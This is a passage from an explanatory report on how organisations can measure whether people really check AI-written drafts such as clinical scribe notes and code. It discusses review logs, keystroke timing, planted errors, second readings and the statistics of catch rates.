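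Among the general public, the logged figures are far lower. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, the machine-written summary above Google's search results. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that chatbot users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. With ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%, yet satisfaction stayed high. These rates probably don't carry over to clinicians, since a physician with a note to sign has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe, but they are a good reason to compare clinicians' 70% with a log.

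Screen layout also affects how many checks a log records. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with a conversational AI that presented its sources in one of four ways. People hovered over sources in a sidebar 33 times on average and sources in a footer 26 times, significantly more than with the other two designs. Yet all four groups included about the same number of citations in their essays (5.4 to 5.5). A scribe vendor could therefore raise its count of "evidence checks" by moving a panel, even if users were no more careful.

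The number of items a reviewer opens also depends on the case, so a low count might just mean the patient was simple. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* logged physicians as they reviewed the records of three complex patients, and counted a clinical note as opened only after five seconds. They opened an average of 16.8 notes and links for one patient and 7.8 for another.

A reviewer may open a source without comparing it with the draft, and the link may lead to the wrong place. The software that Parambath and colleagues tested turns sentences into lists of numbers to compare them, displays only the source sentence most similar to the summary sentence, and classes the match as verified if the similarity is at least 0.70. Suppose a scribe did the same with the transcript of our visit. The man says early on that he takes ten milligrams of lisinopril, and ten minutes later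 the physician says they should go up to twenty. The draft's "continue lisinopril 10 mg" is closer to the earlier remark, so the link would probably lead there. The physician would see apparent support for the wrong dose, and the log would record that she had checked it.

Links to sources don't help a reviewer find omissions, because a missing symptom has no sentence to click on. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* identifies missing information as the main problem with AI summaries of patients' records. A physician could open the source of every line in our note and never see that the man was short of breath.

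### Keystrokes and pauses

Keystroke logs record every key pressed and the time between presses. *Temporal Dynamics of Emotion and Cognition in Human Translation* (2024) describes one public database of translation logs, which has more than 5,000 sessions and 600 hours of text production. Researchers usually assume that people type fluently when the work is easy and pause when they have a problem to solve. If that held for people correcting machine output, pauses would be a sign of thought.

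In 2006, Sharon O'Brien compared easy and difficult passages of machine translation using the pause ratio, the share of working time that the translator spends pausing, and found no significant difference. Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone (2012), in *Average Pause Ratio as an Indicator of Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, suggested that the ratio hides the pattern of pauses. If a passage takes 80 seconds to correct, 40 of them in pauses, the ratio is 0.5 whether the translator paused twice for 20 seconds each or 40 times for one second each.

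They proposed dividing the average length of a pause by the average time per word, which is four seconds in this example. Two long pauses then give 20 ÷ 4 = 5, and 40 short ones give 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. They tested this on the log of one professional translator who corrected 15 passages of a software manual. The new ratio averaged 1.34 in passages with few edits and 0.60 in passages with many, while the old ratio again showed no significant difference. Besides having a sample of one, the test is partly circular, because the researchers used the number of edits to decide which passages were demanding, and each extra edit tends to bring short pauses that lower the average.

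The results also depend on how long a gap must be to count as a pause. The 2012 study mostly used one second, while Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) recommend 300 milliseconds. Bandaru, Carl and Ren (2026), in *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research*, compared several ways of setting the threshold, some adjusted for each person's typing speed, over 478 sessions. They then correlated these thresholds with similar ones for how long the translators' eyes rested on the text, and most of the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4. Translators with longer typing pauses tend to look longer at the text, but the correlation is too weak to infer one person's attention from typing pauses.

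Those translators were also typing whole texts, and reviewers type much less. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) counted 1.33 keystrokes per character of source text when people translated from scratch and 0.54 when they corrected machine output. A physician with a decent draft types even less. Editing took six seconds of each of our 90-second sessions, so keystroke timing covers less than a tenth of the review.

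Keystroke logs record abandoned attempts, which edit distance does not count. If a physician types "40 mg", deletes it and types "20 mg", the log shows that she hesitated over the dose.

### Where the edits fall

A clinic can locate each edit without a keystroke log by comparing the draft with the signed note. Cho and colleagues did this at Irvine. Assessment and treatment plan sections made up 34% of the sections they compared, but contained 59% of the direct swaps of an everyday term for its clinical equivalent. The most frequent swaps were "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug". An edit in the plan therefore shows that the clinician was working in that section, but is weak evidence that she checked the doses.

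The location of edits is more informative over many notes. If one physician's edits nearly always fall in the first third of the note, while colleagues with the same scribe and similar patients edit throughout, she may be stopping her check partway through. The comparison is necessary because some sections get more edits than others. Clinicians at Irvine removed 73% of the everyday terms in the test results section and 35% of those in the plan.

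Seeing the order of the edits requires a log. Edits made from top to bottom suggest that the reviewer worked through the note. A reviewer who goes straight to the dose, corrects it and signs may have known where the risk was, or may have looked at nothing else.

*Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes several writing tools built by researchers that keep this kind of history. CoAuthorViz traces how writers used and altered suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. HaLLMark links each prompt to the text the writer adopted, and InkSync records which text was generated so that someone can check its facts later. A clinic could use a record like InkSync's to mark sentences in a note that the scribe wrote and nobody has fact-checked.

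### Comments and questions

Code reviewers' comments are more informative than most traces because they have content. A reviewer who asks why a program retries a failed payment forever must have looked at that line, unless she pasted in a comment from another AI tool. A lack of comments is much harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have read everything and found nothing to ask.

When Meta assigned an extra expert to risky code changes in the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, reviewers wrote 6% more comments and 9% more long ones (at least 200 characters). Code authors published 5% more versions of their changes. The number of rejections didn't change significantly, but code authors abandoned 13% more changes, perhaps because the comments persuaded them to. This increase wouldn't appear in a record of only approvals and rejections. Reviewers' active viewing time rose by 0.97%, while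 the 0.45% rise in the previous section covers the whole time from publication to landing.

More reviewer activity doesn't always go with a better result. In a later trial with 5,372 risky changes, Meta chose the extra reviewer with a better recommendation model. The recommended reviewers commented 10% more often and viewing time rose by 11%, but the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold didn't differ significantly. Paraspatki and colleagues call their metrics proxy measures of review quality. They also note that earlier studies found correlations between comments and later defects, but causation is hard to establish. For example, a complicated change is likely to attract more comments and have more bugs.

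Comments are less useful in medicine. An AI scribe's draft has no human author to question, and a physician who is unsure about a dose will probably call the pharmacy or the patient, and that call won't appear in the note's log.

### Errors that surface after approval

The traces so far show how the reviewer worked. Some later events show more directly whether an error got through. A physician may write an addendum, a dated addition to a signed note. A developer may revert a merged change, removing it from the main code. A patient or another hospital may complain. These events are closer to what an organisation cares about, because many of them start with someone finding a real mistake in approved text.

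Most mistakes are never corrected later. The number of later corrections is roughly the number of errors that get past review multiplied by the share that somebody notices and records, so a clinic where nobody looks at old notes will have none. The Harbour clinic lets through 300 errors a month. If its staff notice and record one in ten, it will have 30 corrections. A clinic that lets through 100 errors but whose nurses notice and record three in ten will also have 30.

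Correction counts are even less helpful for judging one person. Suppose one Harbour physician lets through 30 errors a month and another lets through 15. If a tenth of those errors are later corrected, the first physician will average three corrections a month and the second one and a half. Chance could easily reverse their order in any month. It would take most of a year to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, and the scribe will probably have changed by then.

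Later corrections can also happen for reasons other than a missed error. A physician may write an addendum because a lab result has arrived, and a developer may revert sound code because the company has dropped the feature. A physician who rereads her old notes will correct more of them than one who never does, so a conscientious reviewer can look worse. To count a correction as a missed error, the clinic has to check that the mistake was in the AI draft, so it must have kept the draft.

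Complaints about a document may not reach the organisation that produced it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation who received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the drugs the patient had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician raised this on a public Reddit forum for medical professionals. Unless somebody also told the hospital that wrote the summary, its log would still show an approved document with no corrections.

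Meta's approach makes some use of this late evidence before release. In Paraspatki and colleagues' trials, a language model trained on labelled past changes estimates the risk that a new change will cause an incident after release. Reviewers see this warning before they approve the change. However, the trials measured whether the predicted risk fell, which can happen without any fall in the number of incidents.

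### Checking that leaves no trace

A third version of the 90-second session shows how a log can miss good checking. The physician remembers raising the dose, so she reads as far as the plan, corrects the dose and signs without opening the transcript. Her check was as good as in the checking session, but a clinic that counted how often reviewers opened the evidence would rate it lower. She might also print the note and read it on paper, or compare it with the prescription in a separate pharmacy program. In either case, her recorded time in the draft could make it seem that she hadn't checked it carefully.

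Recording more programs can show some of the checking that happens outside the draft. *The Effectiveness of Consulting External Resources During Translation and Post-editing*, by Daems, Carl and colleagues, combined two logging tools, CASMACAT and Inputlog, to find out which dictionaries and websites translators used. It covered 40 sessions of translation from scratch and 40 of correcting machine output. Most earlier studies had relied on screen capture. A hospital could log the transcript, the pharmacy system and the web browser in the same way. The log would still miss anything the physician checked against her memory or a printed page, and it would record most of her working day.

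### What logging costs the person logged

*Keystroke dynamics as signal for shallow syntactic parsing* (2016) describes keystroke data as cheap, easy to get and "non-intrusive". Logging doesn't interrupt the typing, but it is intrusive in a way that would matter to an employee, since the log keeps every hesitation and deleted sentence, and she may not know who will read it.

An employee whose manager turns on a keystroke logger has usually agreed to much less than a research participant has. The translator in the study by Lacruz and colleagues was a volunteer who worked in a quiet office with no time limit. The clinicians who tested the click-to-inspect tool agreed to recording, worked on invented patients and received a $25 gift card.

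Keystroke logs also affect patients. A physician might type that a patient may be drinking heavily, then delete the sentence because she decides she has no grounds for it. The signed note is fair to him, but the log still contains the suspicion she chose to keep out of his record.

Keystroke timing reveals so little about how people review that collecting it for that purpose is hard to justify. Scroll position and records of which evidence the reviewer opened are more informative about the review and expose less about the person. A clinic can reduce the intrusion further by keeping only a few results for each note, such as whether the plan was on screen long enough to read, and deleting the raw events after a short period. It could then no longer reconstruct an individual session, even for a physician who wants to show that she checked the dose.

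## Testing the measures with planted errors and second readings

The log of a 40-second approval looks the same whether the draft was right or wrong. To find out whether errors escape more often in quick approvals, an organisation has to know what was wrong with the drafts. It can plant an error by deliberately putting a known mistake into a draft, or arrange a second reading, in which another person independently checks an approved draft.

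### How to plant an error

Suppose the Harbour clinic wants to know what share of the errors in its drafts the physicians catch. It could proceed as follows.

1. A clinician collects real mistakes from past drafts, such as an old dose that the visit had changed, and writes similar ones.
2. The software picks drafts at random and puts one mistake into a copy of each, which only the reviewing physician sees. It also stores the correct text.
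3. The physician reviews these drafts among her other notes, without knowing which they are.
4. When she clicks "sign", the software checks whether she corrected the mistake and displays it to her. It then files the correct text with her other edits.
5. The clinic divides the number of planted errors that physicians corrected by the number it planted.

The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If planted errors resemble real ones, it estimates *c* × *d*, the share of all errors that reviewers catch, which is 25% at Harbour. The catch rate alone doesn't distinguish Dr Adams, who skips notes, from Dr Baker, who overlooks errors, but the time each doctor spent on the notes where they missed errors usually would.

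A clinic can test its other measures in the same way. Say Harbour plants one error in each of 160 drafts. On the figures used so far, its physicians read 50 of those drafts in full and catch 40 errors. Of the other 110 drafts, 72 are open for less than the reading floor.

| Time the draft was open | Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the reading floor | 72 | 0 | 0% |
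| At or above the floor | 88 | 40 | 45% |

The floor predicts misses perfectly here because the example assumes that nobody catches an error without reading the whole draft. In practice, physicians who go straight to the plan will sometimes correct a dose in ten seconds, and the first row would show how often. Harbour could make the same table for edits by splitting the drafts by whether the physician changed anything besides the planted error. If she caught 25% of the planted errors in both groups, edits would not indicate how closely drafts were reviewed at that clinic.

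Only a change to the planted error itself counts as a catch. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) applies this rule to AI systems that review scientific code. The main AI reviewer rejected 46 planted defects, 44 for the planted fault and two for some other reason. The test also included 69 harmless changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Eight AI models each caught 31 to 46 of 47 defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the harmless changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes, although most of their objections identified real weaknesses.

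### How to do a second reading

Harbour could instead draw 200 notes at random from the 2,000 its physicians signed last month. The sample has to include notes that nobody edited or complained about, because suspicious notes alone would overstate the clinic's error rate. A second reader gets each signed note with the recording or transcript of the visit. She doesn't learn who signed it or what that physician changed, since a respected name might reassure her. She marks every error that matters, and the share of notes with at least one estimates the escaped error rate.

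If the clinic has kept the AI drafts, she can check those too and measure how often physicians catch errors, without planting any. Suppose she finds errors in 40 of the 200 drafts, and 30 of those 40 still contain them after signing. The physicians then caught the errors in 10 of the 40 drafts, or 25%.

O'Kane and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of this kind, in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes dictated through speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers cleared about 88% of the notes that had such an error. That is far better than the Harbour result, but dictation differs from an AI-written draft, and professional transcriptionists took part in the work.

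The second reader must be someone other than the person who edited the draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes the UC Davis pilot, in which the raters were the physicians who used the scribe. A physician who overlooks an error while editing will probably overlook it again while rating.

Second readings are slow. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and at that pace 200 notes take 15 hours. Second readings are also inefficient when errors are rare. Harbour would need to reread about 250 notes to see how physicians handled 50 wrong drafts, and Elm Street, where 5% of drafts are wrong, would need to reread about 1,000. Planting errors gives either clinic 50 wrong drafts immediately.

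### Threat images in airport baggage screening

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, was introducing a system called Threat Image Projection. The system displays fictional images of guns and other items at random while screeners work, and records their responses. The principle is older than airport screening, and psychologists were discussing its use with radar operators in the 1960s.

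The software typically projects a pre-recorded threat into 1% to 4% of passenger bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. The main result is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that the screener reports. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

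The hit rate is easier to interpret than a clinic's catch rate. The screener has to decide on every bag's image, so the hit rate is close to a detection rate. The catch rate also depends on coverage.

The screening records are good enough to show how attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projection data from airport checkpoints. When workload was high, the hit rate had fallen by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. That study pooled many screeners, and conclusions about one person need much more care. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over time, using a large library of threats that represent what screeners should find, and allowing for difficulty, because a gun seen end-on in a crowded suitcase is much harder to recognise than one lying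 flat. A clinic would similarly have to avoid comparing a physician whose drafts had five planted omissions of symptoms with one whose drafts had five planted wrong doses.

### Atlassian's experiment with a polished proposal

Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, used planted errors in its own research on how people review documents. Its researchers gave 903 knowledge workers a proposal for reducing IT support tickets. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It described a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by website traffic instead of the number of tickets.

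The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of three versions of the same proposal. The first was unpolished, the second was AI-polished, and the third was also AI-polished but was labeled "Early Draft" and included a request for feedback.

Reviewers spent 62% longer on the unlabelled polished version than on the unpolished one, yet they were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. These are relative differences, so if half of those reading the unpolished version had flagged the missing plan, 39% of those reading the polished version would have. Judged by time on document alone, the polished version would have seemed to get the more thorough review.

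People may have spent the extra time getting through the text, since they read the polished version 31% slower. The experiment compared groups with different texts, so it doesn't show that a slow reader catches less than a fast reader of the same text. But it does mean that a company can't infer better checking from longer reviews if the style of the drafts has changed.

The "Early Draft" version removed almost all of the effect. Managers and people aged 46 or over flagged the flaws about equally often with and without the polish, so the result may depend on the reviewer.

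Atlassian's summary gives no margins of error, and a language model coded the participants' written answers. The test used one document with only two flaws, so the 903 reviewers provide a good deal of evidence about that proposal but less about proposals in general. The participants were also commenting on a colleague's work and were not responsible for approving it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested more varied documents in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans had one planted error each, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. The other two had none, so a participant who objected to everything would do badly.

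Some participants had to answer a question about the plan before giving their final judgement. Asking them what the AI system had assumed in one of its steps reduced overreliance the most, and it did not increase their mental effort. Participants thought a different question, about what would happen if a step failed, was more helpful, so their impressions were a poor guide to what helped them check.

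### Clinicians and wrong AI output

Experiments with clinicians are small, and many test AI advice rather than AI drafts for clinicians to sign. Their results also conflict on whether clinicians who spend more time catch more errors.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) is one of the few papers that timed each review of an AI-written report. One radiologist read 100 AI-written reports beside the X-rays and judged that eight had clinically significant errors. Two weeks later the same radiologist read them again with the AI model's reasoning alongside, and flagged the same eight and three more. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. If the three additional errors were real, the first reading missed three of at least 11. The extra time, the reasoning and the second look could each have helped. *Automation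 bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding design. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI software, at least four weeks apart, and half of the cases had at least one false AI finding.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after incorrect AI advice. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make these mistakes larger. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

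Opening an AI answer's sources can even be associated with worse results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and a physician's first answer had been right, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support the model, and 35% of the time if one did. The physicians had rated the sources themselves, so a log would have recorded careful checking. The questions with misleading sources may have been harder, which would explain part of the gap.

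Experienced physicians seem to catch more AI errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians who wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to give a catch rate, but an older, larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, fits the pattern. Its 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A clinic's catch rate could therefore fall because it hired new physicians, even if nobody read less carefully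 than before.

### Legal text and code

It is easy to check whether a cited case exists. Even so, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. This count includes only errors that reached a filing and were later noticed, so it doesn't show how often lawyers catch fabricated citations.

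Few experiments seem to have had practising lawyers review drafts with planted errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but they tested AI models rather than lawyers. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score (which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right) of 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were right. A lawyer who used it would have to investigate many sound citations and might start to ignore the warnings.

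Much of the recent work on planted bugs in code also tests AI reviewers. The clearest relation between checking effort and errors caught also comes from an AI reviewer. Lijo gave one AI model drafts containing a wrong figure, such as a number from another company's accounts, and limited how many figures it could look up in the source. It caught none of the errors when allowed no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, with 25 defective drafts at each limit. Counts of lookups might predict human catches better than time does, because each lookup is a comparison with the source, while time on screen can include other activity. A clinic would have to test that with its own physicians.

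### How many errors and how many readings

If a second reader checks 100 random approved notes at Elm Street and finds no escaped errors, the true rate of notes with such errors is probably below about 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 notes would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller still. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of clean readings, so 300 clean notes would lower it to 1%.

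A clean sample of 100 is only moderately reassuring, because the error rate could still be 3%, or 60 wrong notes a month at a clinic that signs 2,000. Clinics with high error rates are much easier to identify. With 15% of Harbour's signed notes wrong, a sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong note.

Tests with planted errors need larger samples, because they usually compare two catch rates. The table compares two periods and gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

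| Planted per period | Caught in the first | Caught in the second | Plausible true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 (76%) | 24 (48%) | Fall of 10 to 46 points |
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 10 (50%) | Anything from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 54 |

With 50 errors in each period, the clinic can be fairly sure that physicians are catching fewer, but it can't tell how many fewer. With 20, it can't rule out that nothing has changed. At Harbour, 50 planted errors are 2.5% of a month's notes, within the range airports use.

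Fifty planted errors are too few for judging individual physicians. If ten physicians split them evenly, each gets five, and one who catches four of the five could have a true catch rate from 28% to 99%.

The errors also have to differ from each other. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested different setups for an AI code reviewer on eight cases with planted defects, running each case three times. One setup found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the 24 runs were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017). But three runs on the same defect are hardly independent, and correcting for this weakened the evidence (p = 0.0625). Kwon estimates that settling the question would take 12 to 25 cases, and that more runs of the same eight wouldn't help. Similarly, if ten physicians in a clinic all reviewed the same five planted drafts,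 the 50 results would cover only five errors.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Mistakes that anyone would catch are easy to invent, but a company that planted only those would overestimate its reviewers. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found five textbook programming bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. For bugs that only someone familiar with the business would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model.

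A planted error can also be too trivial to count. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports that were all meant to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who didn't know where the errors were judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. A physician who leaves such a statement in a note may have read it and judged it harmless, but the clinic would record a miss.

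Omissions are the errors most likely to be left out of a planted set, because the natural way to plant a mistake is to write something false. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions.

A clinic can deal with much of this by planting mistakes that second readings have found in its own drafts, including missing symptoms, after clinicians have rated their severity. It can then compare the catch rates from the two methods. If Harbour's physicians caught 45% of planted errors but second readings showed that they caught 25% of real ones, the planted errors would be too easy. Harbour could still compare planted catch rates with each other, but it shouldn't treat 45% as the share of real errors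 that its physicians catch.

### Reviewers who know about the test

Physicians will soon learn that the clinic plants errors, because the software reveals each one after they sign. The test can still work as long as they can't recognise the planted errors, since airport screeners know about projected threats too. But screeners can sometimes recognise the projections. Raters who examined a set of projected images judged that about a third contained visible artefacts or showed unrealistic scenes. A screener could score well by looking for artefacts, which would not help with a real knife. In a note, an odd typeface or a dose that the patient could never have taken might give the planted error away. The clinic can check by asking a few physicians to guess which notes contained one.

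Knowing that some errors are planted may also make people more careful, which was one of the FAA's aims. A physician who checks every dose in case it is planted will also correct the scribe's own mistakes. But the catch rate then describes review only while errors are being planted, and review may get worse when the planting stops.

Planting also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. If only ten of a clinic's 2,000 drafts a month contain an error, planting errors in 50 others makes errors six times as common. Expectations also affected Lijo's AI reviewer, which made about seven fewer lookups per draft when its instructions put the share of drafts with a wrong figure at 3% but the actual share was 30%.

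Second readings avoid both effects, because the physician has already signed the notes when the clinic draws its sample. Harbour could reread notes from a few months when no errors were planted to find out how well its physicians review when nobody is testing them.

### Errors that the second reader misses

According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors when they reread reports. People also tend to miss what they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of them didn't notice it. Similarly, a second reader told to check the doses may not notice that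 the note attributes a spouse's transplant to the patient.

The clinic can measure how many errors its second readers miss by planting errors in the notes they check. If they catch 90% of the planted errors, the clinic can divide the escaped error rate they report by 0.9, so 15% becomes 16.7%. If they find no errors in a sample of 100 notes, the upper limit on the escaped error rate rises from about 3% to 3.3%.

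Another check uses two second readers, A and B, who don't confer. Suppose A finds 30 errors and B finds 24, including 20 that A also found. B has found two thirds of A's errors. If B's 24 are also two thirds of all the errors, the total is 36. The two readers found 34 different errors between them, so they probably missed about two.

That estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, as the deletions were for Litvak's AI systems. Two readers without the transcript would both miss that the note left out the patient's shortness of breath, and their agreement would make the note look better than it is.

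Second readers could also report errors that aren't there, but the RadMatch radiologists seldom did. In 32 readings of reports without planted errors, they marked three errors and judged none of them significant.

Disagreement about what belongs in a note is a bigger problem. The audit of emergency discharge drafts found six cases where the AI system left something out. The researchers then checked 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases, and 21 omitted the same item as the AI draft. The clinic needs a rule for which omissions matter before the second reading begins, or the escaped error rate will depend on who does the reading.

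### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Planting an error in a patient's note is riskier than showing an airport screener a fictional gun. The gun exists only on the screen, so the bag is harmless whatever the screener does, but the text of the note goes into the record. If the software fails, the planted error could give a patient the wrong dose.

The correct draft should stay in the record system throughout, with the planted error only in the copy on the physician's screen, so that a crash or lost connection leaves the correct text in place. The software also has to block prescriptions, letters and messages based on that copy until the physician learns of the error. She must learn of it before she does anything else, or she might remember the wrong dose when the patient phones. Somebody should compare the list of planted errors with the signed notes every day to confirm that none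 got through. Replies to urgent messages are a bad place for planted errors, because even a short delay could do harm.

Software teams can plant errors more easily. The astrophysics researchers put each defect into a copy of their code and sent only the copy through the checks. A company can do the same with a copy that nobody can release to customers.

A clinic that can't guarantee this separation can plant errors in the notes of invented patients and have physicians review them in a training session. This is safe, but physicians who know they are being tested will probably read every word, so the result is close to their detection rate and gives almost no information about coverage. Dr Adams, for example, would get a perfect score even though she skips half of her real notes.

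## Telling spot-checking apart from better drafts over time

Dr Carter signs about 1,000 AI-drafted notes a quarter, or 16 on a working day. One draft in ten contains an error (*e* = 10%), and she notices 80% of the errors in the notes she reads in full (*d* = 80%). In her first quarter with the scribe she read 95% of her notes in full. A year later she reads 60% and signs the rest after a glance. The change was gradual and she never decided to make it, but the drafts were usually fine and her afternoons were long.

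Dr Carter's acceptance rate rose from 92.4% to 95.2% over that year. Her manager thinks the drafts improved and needed fewer corrections, because the scribe's vendor released two updates in the same period. He could be right. If the updates had cut the draft error rate to 6.3% and she had kept reading 95% of her notes, her acceptance rate would also have reached 95.2%.

### Two explanations for one acceptance rate

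| Per 1,000 notes | First quarter | A year later, if she reads less | A year later, if the drafts improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Notes she reads in full | 950 | 600 | 950 |
| Errors she corrects | 76 | 48 | 48 |
| Acceptance rate | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Escaped errors | 24 (2.4%) | 52 (5.2%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Share of errors caught | 76% | 48% | 76% |

The manager sees 48 corrections a quarter whether reviewers have started spot-checking or the drafts have improved. Edit distance doesn't help him, since most corrections are a word or two long either way. But the number of wrong notes in patients' records has more than doubled if reviewers are spot-checking, and has fallen by more than a third if the drafts are better.

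Planted errors distinguish spot-checking from better drafts. Suppose the clinic plants 25 errors in Dr Carter's drafts each quarter, and she catches 19 (76%) in the first quarter. If she then reads less, her catches will fall, say to 12 (48%). If the drafts have improved instead, she will still catch about 19, because a better scribe doesn't make the planted errors easier or harder to find. One quarter is barely enough to judge one physician, though. With 19 catches and then 12, the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 54 percentage points.

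The clinic could also have second readers check her drafts to see whether the scribe has improved, but they would need to read more than 200 from each period. With 200, they would find about 20 wrong drafts in the first period and 13 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

People can also check less while the drafts improve, and this probably happens often, since people relax as a tool gets better. If the drafts improve to 6.3% and Dr Carter's coverage falls to 60%, her acceptance rate rises to 97.0% and she misses 33 errors per 1,000 notes, up from 24 at the start, even though the scribe is better. At the new error rate, she could have let her coverage fall to 77% and still missed only 24.

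### What the averages hide

Suppose Dr Carter takes 90 seconds to read a note in full and 10 seconds to skim and sign one. Over the year, her mean time on document falls from 86 to 58 seconds because she skims more notes. It would fall by the same amount if she instead read faster, taking about 60 seconds per note, or 300 words a minute for a 300-word note.

| Time the note is open | First quarter | She skims more notes | She reads faster |
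|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 seconds | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| About 60 seconds | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| About 90 seconds | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Mean | 86 seconds | 58 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Median | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |

The median is even worse than the mean here, though analysts often prefer it because a few windows left open by mistake can't distort it. As long as Dr Carter reads more than half of her notes, the middle note is one she has read, so her median would stay at 90 seconds until her coverage fell to 50%, then drop suddenly to 10 seconds.

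A manager could tell the two apart by looking at the whole distribution of review times. If the reviewer is reading faster, the main group of notes moves to a shorter time, whereas if she is spot-checking, that group stays where it was but loses notes to a group near zero. Faster reading may also do harm, since she may notice less, but it needs a different remedy.

Real times vary much more than this because notes differ in length and phone calls interrupt people. The clinic needs a way to tell the groups apart when their times overlap.

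### A method from research on tests

Students who take a test that doesn't count towards their grades sometimes answer a question within two or three seconds, too fast to have read it. Test researchers have studied this "rapid guessing" since the 1990s, and have developed several ways to tell guesses from real attempts, mostly from response times.

The simplest method uses a time threshold for each question and counts any faster answer as a guess. One common rule sets the threshold at 10% of the average time people take on the question, up to a maximum of ten seconds. For Dr Carter's first-quarter notes, that would be just under nine seconds, which would miss most of her 10-second skims. The rule is deliberately cautious, to avoid labelling quick students as guessers. A clinic can instead base its threshold on the reading floor, the shortest time in which someone could plausibly read the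 note.

Deborah Schnipke and David Scrams proposed a different approach in 1997, the two-group mixture model. It treats the recorded times as a blend of two overlapping distributions and estimates both from the data. If *p* is the share of skimmed notes, the distribution of all times *t* is

*f*(*t*) = *p* × *skim*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × *read*(*t*)

where *skim* and *read* are the distributions of times for skimmed and fully read notes. Analysts usually assume that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve in each group, since times can't go below zero and have a long tail.

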